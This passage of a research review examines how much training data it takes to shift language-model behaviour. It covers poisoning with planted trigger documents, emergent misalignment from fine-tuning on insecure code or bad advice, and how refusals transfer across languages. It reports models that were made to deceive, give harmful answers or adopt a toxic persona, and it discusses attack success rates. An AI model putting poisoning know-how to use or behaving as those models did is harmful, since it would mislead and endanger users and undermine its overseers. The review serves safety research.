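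A larger model gets further into the diminishing returns of web text, so facts become worthwhile at a smaller share. With 200 units, the invented model would start learning them at just under 5%. If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size M with exponent α, the critical ratio is

r* ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

where p is how often each fact appears within its own source. Gu and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a biography had to appear before models of different sizes learned it. The required frequency fell as M^1.15, close to the M^1.28 that they predicted from the web-text loss. At the measured rate, doubling the model cuts the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

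*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) provides some independent support for the mechanism. It trained models of several sizes on a fixed mixture of math and general knowledge, tracked the loss on each source, and concluded that pretraining divides capacity between sources.

### How both findings could be true

Part of the conflict arises because the corpus grew in proportion to the model in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, at about 20 tokens per weight. The number of appearances a fact needs is its required share times the size of the corpus. If the required share scales as M^−1.15, where M is the number of weights, and the corpus scales as M, that number scales as M^−0.15. It would fall by about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tests at 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a drop of that size. A required share that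 shrinks with model size can therefore look like a constant number of appearances.

This can't explain everything, because Souly and colleagues also varied the data for models of a fixed size. The same number of documents worked when they gave their two smaller models half or double the usual amount of text, and their fine-tuning sets varied in size by a factor of 100. At least for triggered behaviors, the number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Three main explanations could account for why these behaviors differ from facts.

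A single behavior takes up much less of a model's capacity than 320,000 biographies. Gu and colleagues tested how the number of facts affects recall. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when these made up 30% of the training data. Recall rose to 40% when the researchers kept a random 56% of the biographies, but was near zero when they kept 62.5%. They also found critical ratios for two single skills, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers, so simplicity alone may not remove the threshold. The very long training runs that separate the effect of share from the effect of number covered only biographies. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

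If clean documents never include a trigger, they don't contradict what the corrupted documents teach the model to do when it appears. When clean data do contradict the corrupted examples, the threshold should depend more on their share of the data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n corrupted ones. For a task with n = 100, that is about 1% of the data, or 10 examples in a set of 1,000 and 1,000 in a set of 100,000. They proved this for several simplified tasks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage to a language model, without a trigger, rises as a power law in the share of corrupted tokens. But their comparisons kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the share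 and the number of corrupted tokens rose together and their effects can't be separated. A direct test would teach the same behavior with and without a trigger in corpora of several sizes.

The results may differ because the models had different amounts of spare capacity. The 70-million-weight model was trained on about 460 tokens per weight even in its shorter runs, compared with about 20 in most of the poisoning runs. It had probably used up its capacity, while the poisoned models may have had plenty left. Neither study tests this explanation across both kinds of learning, but planting the triggered behavior in one of the small, heavily trained models would test it.

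Forgetting may matter as well. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into pretraining text up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, models with 8 billion weights memorized passages less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviors too.

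A simple model shows how forgetting can turn a number into a share. Suppose each relevant example adds one unit of learning, and that learning decays to 37% of its strength over the next T training examples. With a share f of relevant examples in a set of N, the level at the end is

level = f × T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

If N is much smaller than T, this is close to f × N, the number of relevant examples. If N is much larger, it is close to f × T, which depends only on the share. With T at 100,000 and a required level of 200:

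| Total examples | Relevant examples needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 210 | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.32% |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 0.2% |

On this account, T would be very long for a behavior tied to a rare trigger and shorter for facts that compete with thousands of similar ones. The account would also explain why models failed to learn biographies that made up a small share of the training data, however long training lasted. That result therefore doesn't settle whether capacity or forgetting is responsible.

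### What is known about wanted behaviors

Studies of wanted behaviors are much smaller, and none varies the number and share of examples independently over a comparable range. Guan and colleagues' sweep over preference pairs gives mixed evidence. Halving attack success took about as many useful pairs in the diluted data as in the filtered data, which favors a threshold based on number, but training on the full unfiltered set still worked less well than training on its useful pairs alone.

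Two experiments kept the number of safety examples fixed and changed the rest:

- In the scan of general data for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the refusals' own share fell from about 76% to 34%, yet the model still refused at least 14 of the 16 harmful test requests at every setting.
- Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, used 1,000 safety examples and raised their share from 10% to 80%. Larger shares made the model safer and helped the safety training survive later fine-tuning, but made the model less useful. Reaching 80% means cutting the ordinary examples from 9,000 to 250, so some of the lost usefulness may come simply from having less ordinary data.

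The share therefore seems to have some influence on refusals even when the number of examples stays the same. Both experiments cover shares of 10% or more, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining experiments on planted documents. Neither shows what effect 1,000 refusals would have in a set of 10 million examples.

Either answer is plausible for refusals. The share should matter because refusals have no secret trigger and pretraining text contains many helpful answers to harmful requests. But refusing may need little new capacity. Gu and colleagues assume that their two sources have no information in common, whereas *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that different kinds of text share basic skills and differ mainly in rare, specialized knowledge. If refusals mostly reuse what the model has already learned from web text, they would take up little of its capacity.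 The closest result from the poisoning experiments is also encouraging, since 50 to 100 corrective examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's learned habit of switching languages. However, those examples were used to undo a habit the model had been taught, and the researchers didn't vary the amount of other data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data lowered a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that part of the effect survived post-training. All the models had 6.9 billion weights, so the result can't show how the required amount of such data changes with model size.

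The right amount may also fall between a fixed number and a fixed share. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed specialized music data into pretraining and looked for the share that gave the lowest loss on music. When the corpus had up to about 30 billion tokens, the best share was 10%, or at most about 3 billion tokens of music. At 200 billion tokens, it was 2–5%, or 4 to 10 billion. The best amount grew more slowly than the corpus because larger shares repeated the same music data until the model overfitted. A developer with a small alignment dataset would face the same limit and might have to write new examples to maintain a given share.

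## How much bad data makes a model broadly misaligned?

The attackers who planted documents chose both the bad behavior and its trigger, but bad data can also change a model in ways that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. It is the most studied case of a behavior spreading far beyond its training data, and several groups have measured how it changes with the amount or share of bad data.

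### Insecure code and the usual score

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They also trained a version on requests for the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the code alone doesn't explain the misalignment.

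Betley and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps the same. Models trained repeatedly on 500 examples were less misaligned than models trained once on all 6,000. Both datasets contained only insecure code, so the share of bad data can't explain the difference. But they tested too few dataset sizes to locate a threshold.

Most later studies copy the scoring method used by Betley and colleagues. Another language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed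 in advance.

The best-known explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) split a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other behavior. If so, a small amount of bad data could have a large effect, because it strengthens a character the model has already learned.

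### A sudden change during training

Some of the evidence for a threshold comes from following a single training run. Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced fine-tuning to a very small set of added weights, which can push the model's activity in only one direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change was visible in the added weights, and in the model's behavior when Turner and colleagues scaled those weights up. The same paper describes Arnold and Lörch's finding that behavior changes well after the training updates peak in size.

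Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, then had a judge score the versions' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a scale of 0 to 10. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap in scores between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8, by which point the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then widened sharply.

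Each step used 128 new examples, and the models saw each example only once, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. Eight steps are about 1,000 examples. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint with no significant gap came after 1,000 to 4,600 examples. These figures are rough because a larger test might have detected a gap earlier, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run isn't the same as a finished run on less data. But a cutoff at 30 can't have produced the sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1, because the measure was an average score.

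Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one. The two consistent models both had more than 200 billion weights, which Schreiber and Goldstein take as a sign that models need a minimum size to become misaligned. But that minimum can't be general. Wang and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights by training it on bad advice instead of code.

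### Varying the share of bad data

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad, and it was mild. Because the total was fixed, 25% of the health answers also meant 1,500 wrong answers.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same total amount of data for code, finance, health and law, and varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. They report a threshold at 50% correct data for how well a model answers questions in the field it was trained on. Their statements about alignment conflict. In the discussion, they apply the 50% threshold to alignment too, but when describing the plotted results, they report noticeable misalignment only above 75% incorrect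 data, and none for code at any share.

One reason for the later threshold may be that the evaluation used only the model's most probable answer, which can be harmless even if a fifth of sampled answers would be misaligned.

The third sweep, from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat rather than with good code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time at every share of insecure code up to 90%.

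| Study | Bad data | Rest of the data | Share of bad data at which misalignment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | subtly wrong health advice | correct health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | insecure code | secure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | wrong finance, health or legal answers | correct answers | above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | wrong code | correct code | none up to 90% |
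| Dubiński and colleagues | insecure code | ordinary chat | above 90% |

In the last row, going from 90% to 100% insecure code adds only a ninth more bad data, but it removes the last of the good data. The jump in misalignment therefore probably comes from losing the chat examples, a small share of which is enough to keep answers to the standard questions aligned. This would also explain why secure code gave less protection in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, since chat is much closer to the test questions.

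The misalignment was still present, and it showed when Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template, which resembled the training data. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time. At 90%, the figures were 25% and 43%. For GPT-4o, most of the rise in misaligned answers therefore happens below a 20% share when the template is used, while with the standard questions, the threshold is above 90%.

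The same pattern appeared with recipes. After training on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 9% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Average misalignment across questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others it peaked at a middle share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and concluded that these declines were not due to chance.

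*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that distance from the training data predicts which questions are affected most. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the bad examples in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Refusals of harmful requests spread in a similar way. A threshold for broad misalignment therefore depends on how far the test prompts are from the training data.

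The amount needed also depends on which bad examples the data contain and how they are presented. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment, and concluded that sorting data into good and bad is too simple. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. This suggests that the number of bad examples is a poor measure of how much misalignment they will cause.

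### Changes at much smaller doses

Other measures change at much lower fractions of bad data than scores on the standard questions do. In the mixtures of health advice and of code that Wang and colleagues tested, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

An exploratory test on two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, found a similar gap. The models trained on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The test compared each model's internal activity with that of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activity drifted 28% as far as it did with 100%, and with 10% it drifted 45% as far. Judges who read the models' answers saw almost no misalignment until the share of bad advice reached 100%, or 50% when the questions were optimized to expose it. But drift in a model's activity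 is not the same as misalignment, and some of it may reflect a change of style or subject. The toxic persona feature is better evidence, because Wang and colleagues showed that it affects behavior.

Small amounts of bad data also lower models' scores on honesty tests. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to about 10,000 ordinary instructions. They compared the models' answers to plain questions with their answers under pressure to lie. Adding 1%, or roughly 100 bad examples, lowered a Qwen model's honesty score by 25% and a Llama model's by 8%.

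Hu and colleagues also report that, on a separate test, clear deception takes 2% bad data in Qwen and 30% in Llama. The evidence for these thresholds is much weaker. The percentages correspond to a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% is a difference of seven answers, which could easily be chance. Llama's rate went from 25.7% with no bad data to 30.6% with 30% bad data, but was back at 26.7% with 50%.

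### What the cutoff at 30 does

The difference between the early and late signs may come partly from the cutoff, which can make a gradual change look sudden, as with refusal rates. Suppose that each extra 20% of bad data lowers a model's average alignment score by 15 points, and that the scores of individual answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| Share of bad data | Average score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 50 |
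|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 75 | 0% | 1% |
| 40% | 60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 60% | 45 | 7% | 69% |
| 80% | 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 100% | 15 | 93% | 100% |

The average score falls linearly as the dose of bad data rises. With the usual cutoff, however, a researcher sees no misalignment at a 40% dose and near-total misalignment at 100%. The misalignment rate rises from 10% to 90% between doses of 63% and 97%, a transition width (the ratio of the two doses) of about 1.5. Raising the cutoff to 50 lowers the dose that produces 50% misalignment from 80% to 53%.

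The table's result depends on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that every answer scores either 90 or 10, and that more bad data only makes 10s more common. The misalignment rate then rises in proportion to the fall in the average, and any cutoff between 10 and 90 gives the same rate. Misaligned models often give mostly normal answers and a few terrible ones, so the table probably exaggerates the effect.

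Real scores still lie close enough to the cutoff for it to matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the cutoff, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf found that the judge in that study used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

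Nadaf also shows that the misalignment rate can stay nearly flat and then rise steeply without a sudden change in learning. Nadaf extracted a few directions of internal activity that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one from an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Adding these directions to the model's activity at increasing strengths, with no training, gave judged misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%.

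*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cutoff by plotting the average judge score against the training loss for several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly as the logarithm of the loss fell, with some fluctuation. This supports the view that the metric creates the jump, but only indirectly, because the plots use loss rather than the amount of bad data. If the loss fell suddenly at some amount of bad data, misalignment would jump there too. Average scores can change sharply, at least over training time, as Schreiber and Goldstein found.

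### Challenges to the effect itself

In 2026, several groups questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and concluded that length largely explained the rapid recovery.

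Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment and also looked for the transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. They found a sharp turn in the path of the added weights at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the change in behavior and did not recur in later phases. The tests show that the transition is not a dependable sign of misalignment, but because they covered only one base model, they do not show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs.

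Their result makes it harder to interpret findings that a small amount of corrective data can realign a model. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Length is a less obvious explanation there, since the harmful and corrective data were both code. But correct health advice worked almost as quickly, and its answers look nothing like code. To measure how many good examples cancel a given number of bad ones, researchers first have to match the examples' length and format.

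Nadaf's experiments address part of this criticism. One compared the first training update on insecure code with the first update on identical code presented in the request as educational. Although the answers were exactly the same length, the insecure version shifted the model further toward misaligned answers. The difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both versions, and ordinary chat shifted the model further than either. After full training, judges found no more misalignment in the insecure version than in the educational one. A second experiment gives stronger support. When Nadaf blocked the "reckless speaker" directions throughout training on bad advice, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. The bad advice therefore acts through a specific part of the model's activity. But blocking that part also stopped the model from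 learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune music, and on answers about bodily waste. They classified 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. A 5% rate after fine-tuning on a small amount of bad data could therefore arise because the data are odd rather than because they are harmful.

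Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this with matched controls. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and for 12 of these they also trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the effect. But the good answers were ordinary, so the controls don't show how much misalignment strange but harmless data causes. Some researchers count misalignment from such data as emergent misalignment, while Gupta and colleagues treat it as a background rate to subtract. Subtracting it is safer in an experiment that varies the amount of bad data, with a harmless dataset of equal size and similar oddness as the control for each amount.

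Domingues and colleagues also replaced the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviors, including deception, flattery, discrimination and toxic language. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions could score very differently on these behaviors. Two doses with the same overall rate may therefore have different effects, and a smooth overall curve could combine a sharp threshold for deception with a gradual rise in bad advice. None of the dose sweeps used all eight scores.

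### No safe dose so far

The sweeps do not show a single amount of bad data below which a model is unaffected. The thresholds between 25% and more than 90% mark where misalignment becomes visible on a few questions unlike the training data, using a strict cutoff. Honesty scores and internal features change at 1–5% bad data, the lowest shares tested in these experiments, so a real threshold could still lie lower. A developer who trains a model on partly bad data and finds no misalignment on the standard questions has learned little about how it answers questions that resemble that data.

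A better dose experiment would keep the clean data and the number of updates fixed and add, say, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 distinct bad examples, with several random selections and seeds at each size. It would report both the average score and the share of scores below 30, for questions similar to the bad data and questions far from it. If the averages stayed flat and then fell steeply at the same dose under every judge, that would be good evidence of a data threshold for broad misalignment.

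## How much alignment data does each language need?

Models can generalize bad behavior far beyond their training examples. Developers who write most of their alignment data in English rely on good behavior generalizing too, through cross-lingual transfer, in which a behavior trained in one language appears in another. A new language may need no alignment examples of its own if transfer works well, but each language has its own data threshold if transfer fails.

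### Two amounts that can fall short

Refusals learned in English can fail in another language for at least two reasons. The model may have seen too little pretraining text in that language to understand the request or write a sensible answer. Or it may understand the request but have seen too few alignment examples of refusing such requests in that language. There could therefore be one threshold for the amount of pretraining text in a language and another for the number of alignment examples.

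A simple model shows how easily researchers could confuse the two. Suppose pretraining coverage sets a ceiling c on the refusal rate, and n alignment examples in the language move the model toward that ceiling:

refusal rate = c × n / (n + 100)

Whatever the ceiling, 100 examples take the model halfway to it. But the number of examples that gives a 50% refusal rate depends heavily on c:

| Ceiling set by pretraining | Examples for 50% refusal |
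|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 90% | 125 |
| 70% | 250 |
| 60% | 500 |
| 55% | 1,000 |
| 50% or lower | never reached |

In this example, low-resource languages, which have little pretraining text, respond to alignment data at the same rate as other languages, but no amount of it raises their ceiling. A researcher who used the same 50% cutoff for every language would wrongly conclude that low-resource languages need far more alignment data. Measuring each language against its own ceiling avoids this mistake.

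### Forty examples, or two to three languages

The early estimates were very low. They concern following instructions in general, not safety.

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 instructions with responses. When they replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, the model followed instructions in those languages substantially better. When they repeated the experiment with only five non-English languages, the same small share of examples also helped in six languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

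This result doesn't show where a threshold lies, although it is often a reason for optimism. The researchers tested nothing between zero and 40 examples, and the next mixture had about ten times as many. Any threshold could be at 40, at 10 or at a single example. The curve also starts well above zero, because fine-tuning in one language carried over to the rest. A judge model compared each version with one fine-tuned entirely in the test language, on a scale where 50 means equally good. Even the version trained only on Hindi, which transferred worst, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

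Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tested how many languages fine-tuning data must include. Their main model was a Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, whose pretraining text was more than 90% English. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. In open-ended chat, answers in languages with medium or high pretraining coverage became much more helpful when a second language was added, and their helpfulness leveled off at three languages. They concluded that two to three languages are necessary and sufficient.

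Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had little pretraining text, hardly benefited. The model's answers looked like the right language but were mostly nonsense. This is consistent with a low limit on how much the model could improve in these languages.

The jump from one language to two comes partly from the scoring. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest score to any answer in the wrong language, even a helpful English reply to a German question. Much of the improvement may come from learning to reply in the user's language, which is a matter of format. The gains were marginal on a task where the model only had to find an answer in a passage. PaLM 2 had less to learn because it replied in the right language whichever language Shaham and colleagues had used for fine-tuning.

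Each added language also added 200 examples, so "two to three languages" could equally mean 200 to 400 non-English examples. Shaham and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the number of languages by dividing a fixed number of examples evenly among one to six languages. Performance in unseen languages improved up to about four languages and then leveled off. This resembles the effect of task diversity on a smaller scale.

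### Refusals taught in one language and tested in others

Safety studies from 2026 use far more examples and find that transfer is substantial but uneven. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, with a refusal and a harmful answer for each request. They used preference training (DPO) to teach Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights to refuse again after other developers had deliberately disabled their refusals.

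In one set of runs, they trained the smaller model on a single language at a time, always with 2,889 pairs. Before training, its attack success rate averaged 59%. Afterwards it was:

| Training language | Attack success, same language | Attack success, average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
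| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Every row uses the same number of examples, so how much an example helps depends on its language. Latvian examples reduced harmful compliance in every language, but they left about eight times as much of it in other languages as English examples did. Pretraining coverage can't be the only reason, since Italian examples did worse than Polish ones even though Italian has more coverage.

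The researchers also compared four mixtures of languages. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and the other six languages as low-resource. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
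| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

With the larger model, English pairs produced most of the drop in attack success, and adding data in the low-resource languages removed most of what remained. In Slovenian, attack success fell from 73% to 20% with English pairs alone, to 11% with the six high-resource languages, and to 1.5% with all 12.

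The smaller model appears to do better in low-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages, probably because it often stopped replying in the language of the request. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, so it lowers the attack success rate, but the model has not learned to refuse in Slovak. The larger model almost always replied in the right language. Similarly, the original smaller chatbot complied with 0.6% of the harmful requests in English and about a third of those in Slovenian and Latvian, while the original larger one stayed below 8% in every language.

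Two features of the design make these results weaker evidence about thresholds. The mixtures differ in size by a factor of 12, so either the additional pairs or the additional languages could explain the improvement. Both models had learned to refuse before other developers disabled the behavior, so the training may only have restored it.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared English safety data alone with the same data plus translations into nine other languages. They updated less than 1% of each model's weights, chosen because those weights seemed to carry refusals. The figures are average attack success rates on two multilingual tests:

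| Model | Test | English data only | With nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Adding the other languages cut Qwen's rate by about two thirds on both tests. It is unclear whether English data alone helped Qwen on MultiJail. Miao and colleagues give the untrained model's rate as 15% in this comparison and 28% in another, so English-only training made the model worse by the first figure and slightly better by the second. Adding translations also enlarged the training set, so the gain may not come only from the variety of languages.

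A model can nevertheless become safer in a language without any alignment examples in that language. When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the average attack success rate on MultiJail in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect with a method that needs no written refusals. The method uses two copies of the same model and trains the student copy to answer more like the teacher copy. The teacher is given a harmful request in both English and another language, and is told to reason in English and then answer in the other language. The student is given only the request in the other language. The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The failure rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights fell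 from 70% to between 4% and 6% in Swahili, which was not one of the training languages.

If a model already knows a language reasonably well and gets enough safety examples in other languages, it may therefore need none in that language. But none of these studies tested intermediate amounts of safety data within a language. Krasnodębska and colleagues used either 2,889 pairs or none, while Miao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues either included a language or left it out, so their results can't show whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

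Researchers could repeat a fine-grained sweep, like the one suggested earlier for refusals, in several languages while holding the English data fixed. This would show whether low pretraining coverage lowers the ceiling, raises the number of examples needed to get halfway to it, or both.

### A shared refusal direction

Research on models' internal activity offers a reason why refusals transfer so well between some languages. While a model reads a request, its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. They average these points over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and subtract:

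refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result is a vector pointing from "harmless" to "harmful". Earlier work on English found that activity along this single direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions in 14 languages and found them nearly parallel (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*). Interfering with the English direction weakened refusals in every language they tested, as did interfering with the German, Chinese or Thai direction. If languages share one refusal mechanism, alignment data in a new language only have to connect harmful requests to it, which should take fewer examples than building a new mechanism.

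"Safety-aligned" in the title refers to languages in which the models already refused reliably, which did not include Yoruba. The models also separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakened the refusal signal.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much less encouraging result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

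retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. In an invented example with two numbers, suppose the English difference is (3, 0). A language with a difference of (2.7, 0.5) retains 8.1/9, or 90%, of the English direction. One with a difference of (0.2, 2.5) retains 0.6/9, or 7%. Harmful requests also change the model's activity a good deal in this second language, but in a mostly different direction.

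Of the 12 reported combinations of language and model, 11 retained less than 10%, and six of those had negative figures. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. All the models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Before computing the direction for a language, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful requests that the model did not tend to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter. If a model doesn't recognize a request in Hausa as harmful, its activity won't move toward refusal, even if a shared direction exists. Interfering with the English direction also made refusal in Yoruba even weaker, which suggests that the shared mechanism works when a request activates it. Oppong and colleagues also measured internal activity rather than answers, so a retained share of 6% doesn't mean that a model refuses 6% of the time.

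Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found a pattern between these extremes. They identified the units in each model that react most differently to harmful and harmless requests, and measured how many of them two languages share. The overlap was high among high-resource languages and lower for low-resource ones. Strengthening the English units reduced harmful answers in several other languages, but by very different amounts.

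Larger models were generally safer in both English and Bengali, though a gap between the languages remained. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights gave 60, 61 and 16 unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests in English, and 182, 157 and 98 in Bengali. The partial overlap that Liang and colleagues found suggests that transfer weakens gradually as languages become rarer in the pretraining data. A sharp threshold in coverage is still possible, but nobody can identify one from a handful of languages with unknown amounts of text.

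### Can pretraining coverage predict transfer?

The systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies and lists uneven pretraining coverage and too little preference data from native speakers among the main causes of weak transfer. A developer who knew how safety depends on pretraining coverage could estimate in advance which languages need their own alignment data.

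The two early studies seem to disagree about this, but their questions differed. Kew and colleagues looked at the language in which they tested the model and concluded that coverage was the main limit on transfer. Shaham and colleagues looked at the language in which they fine-tuned the model and found no significant link. They also chose their 12 main languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, so they had no really rare languages in which a lack of coverage might show.

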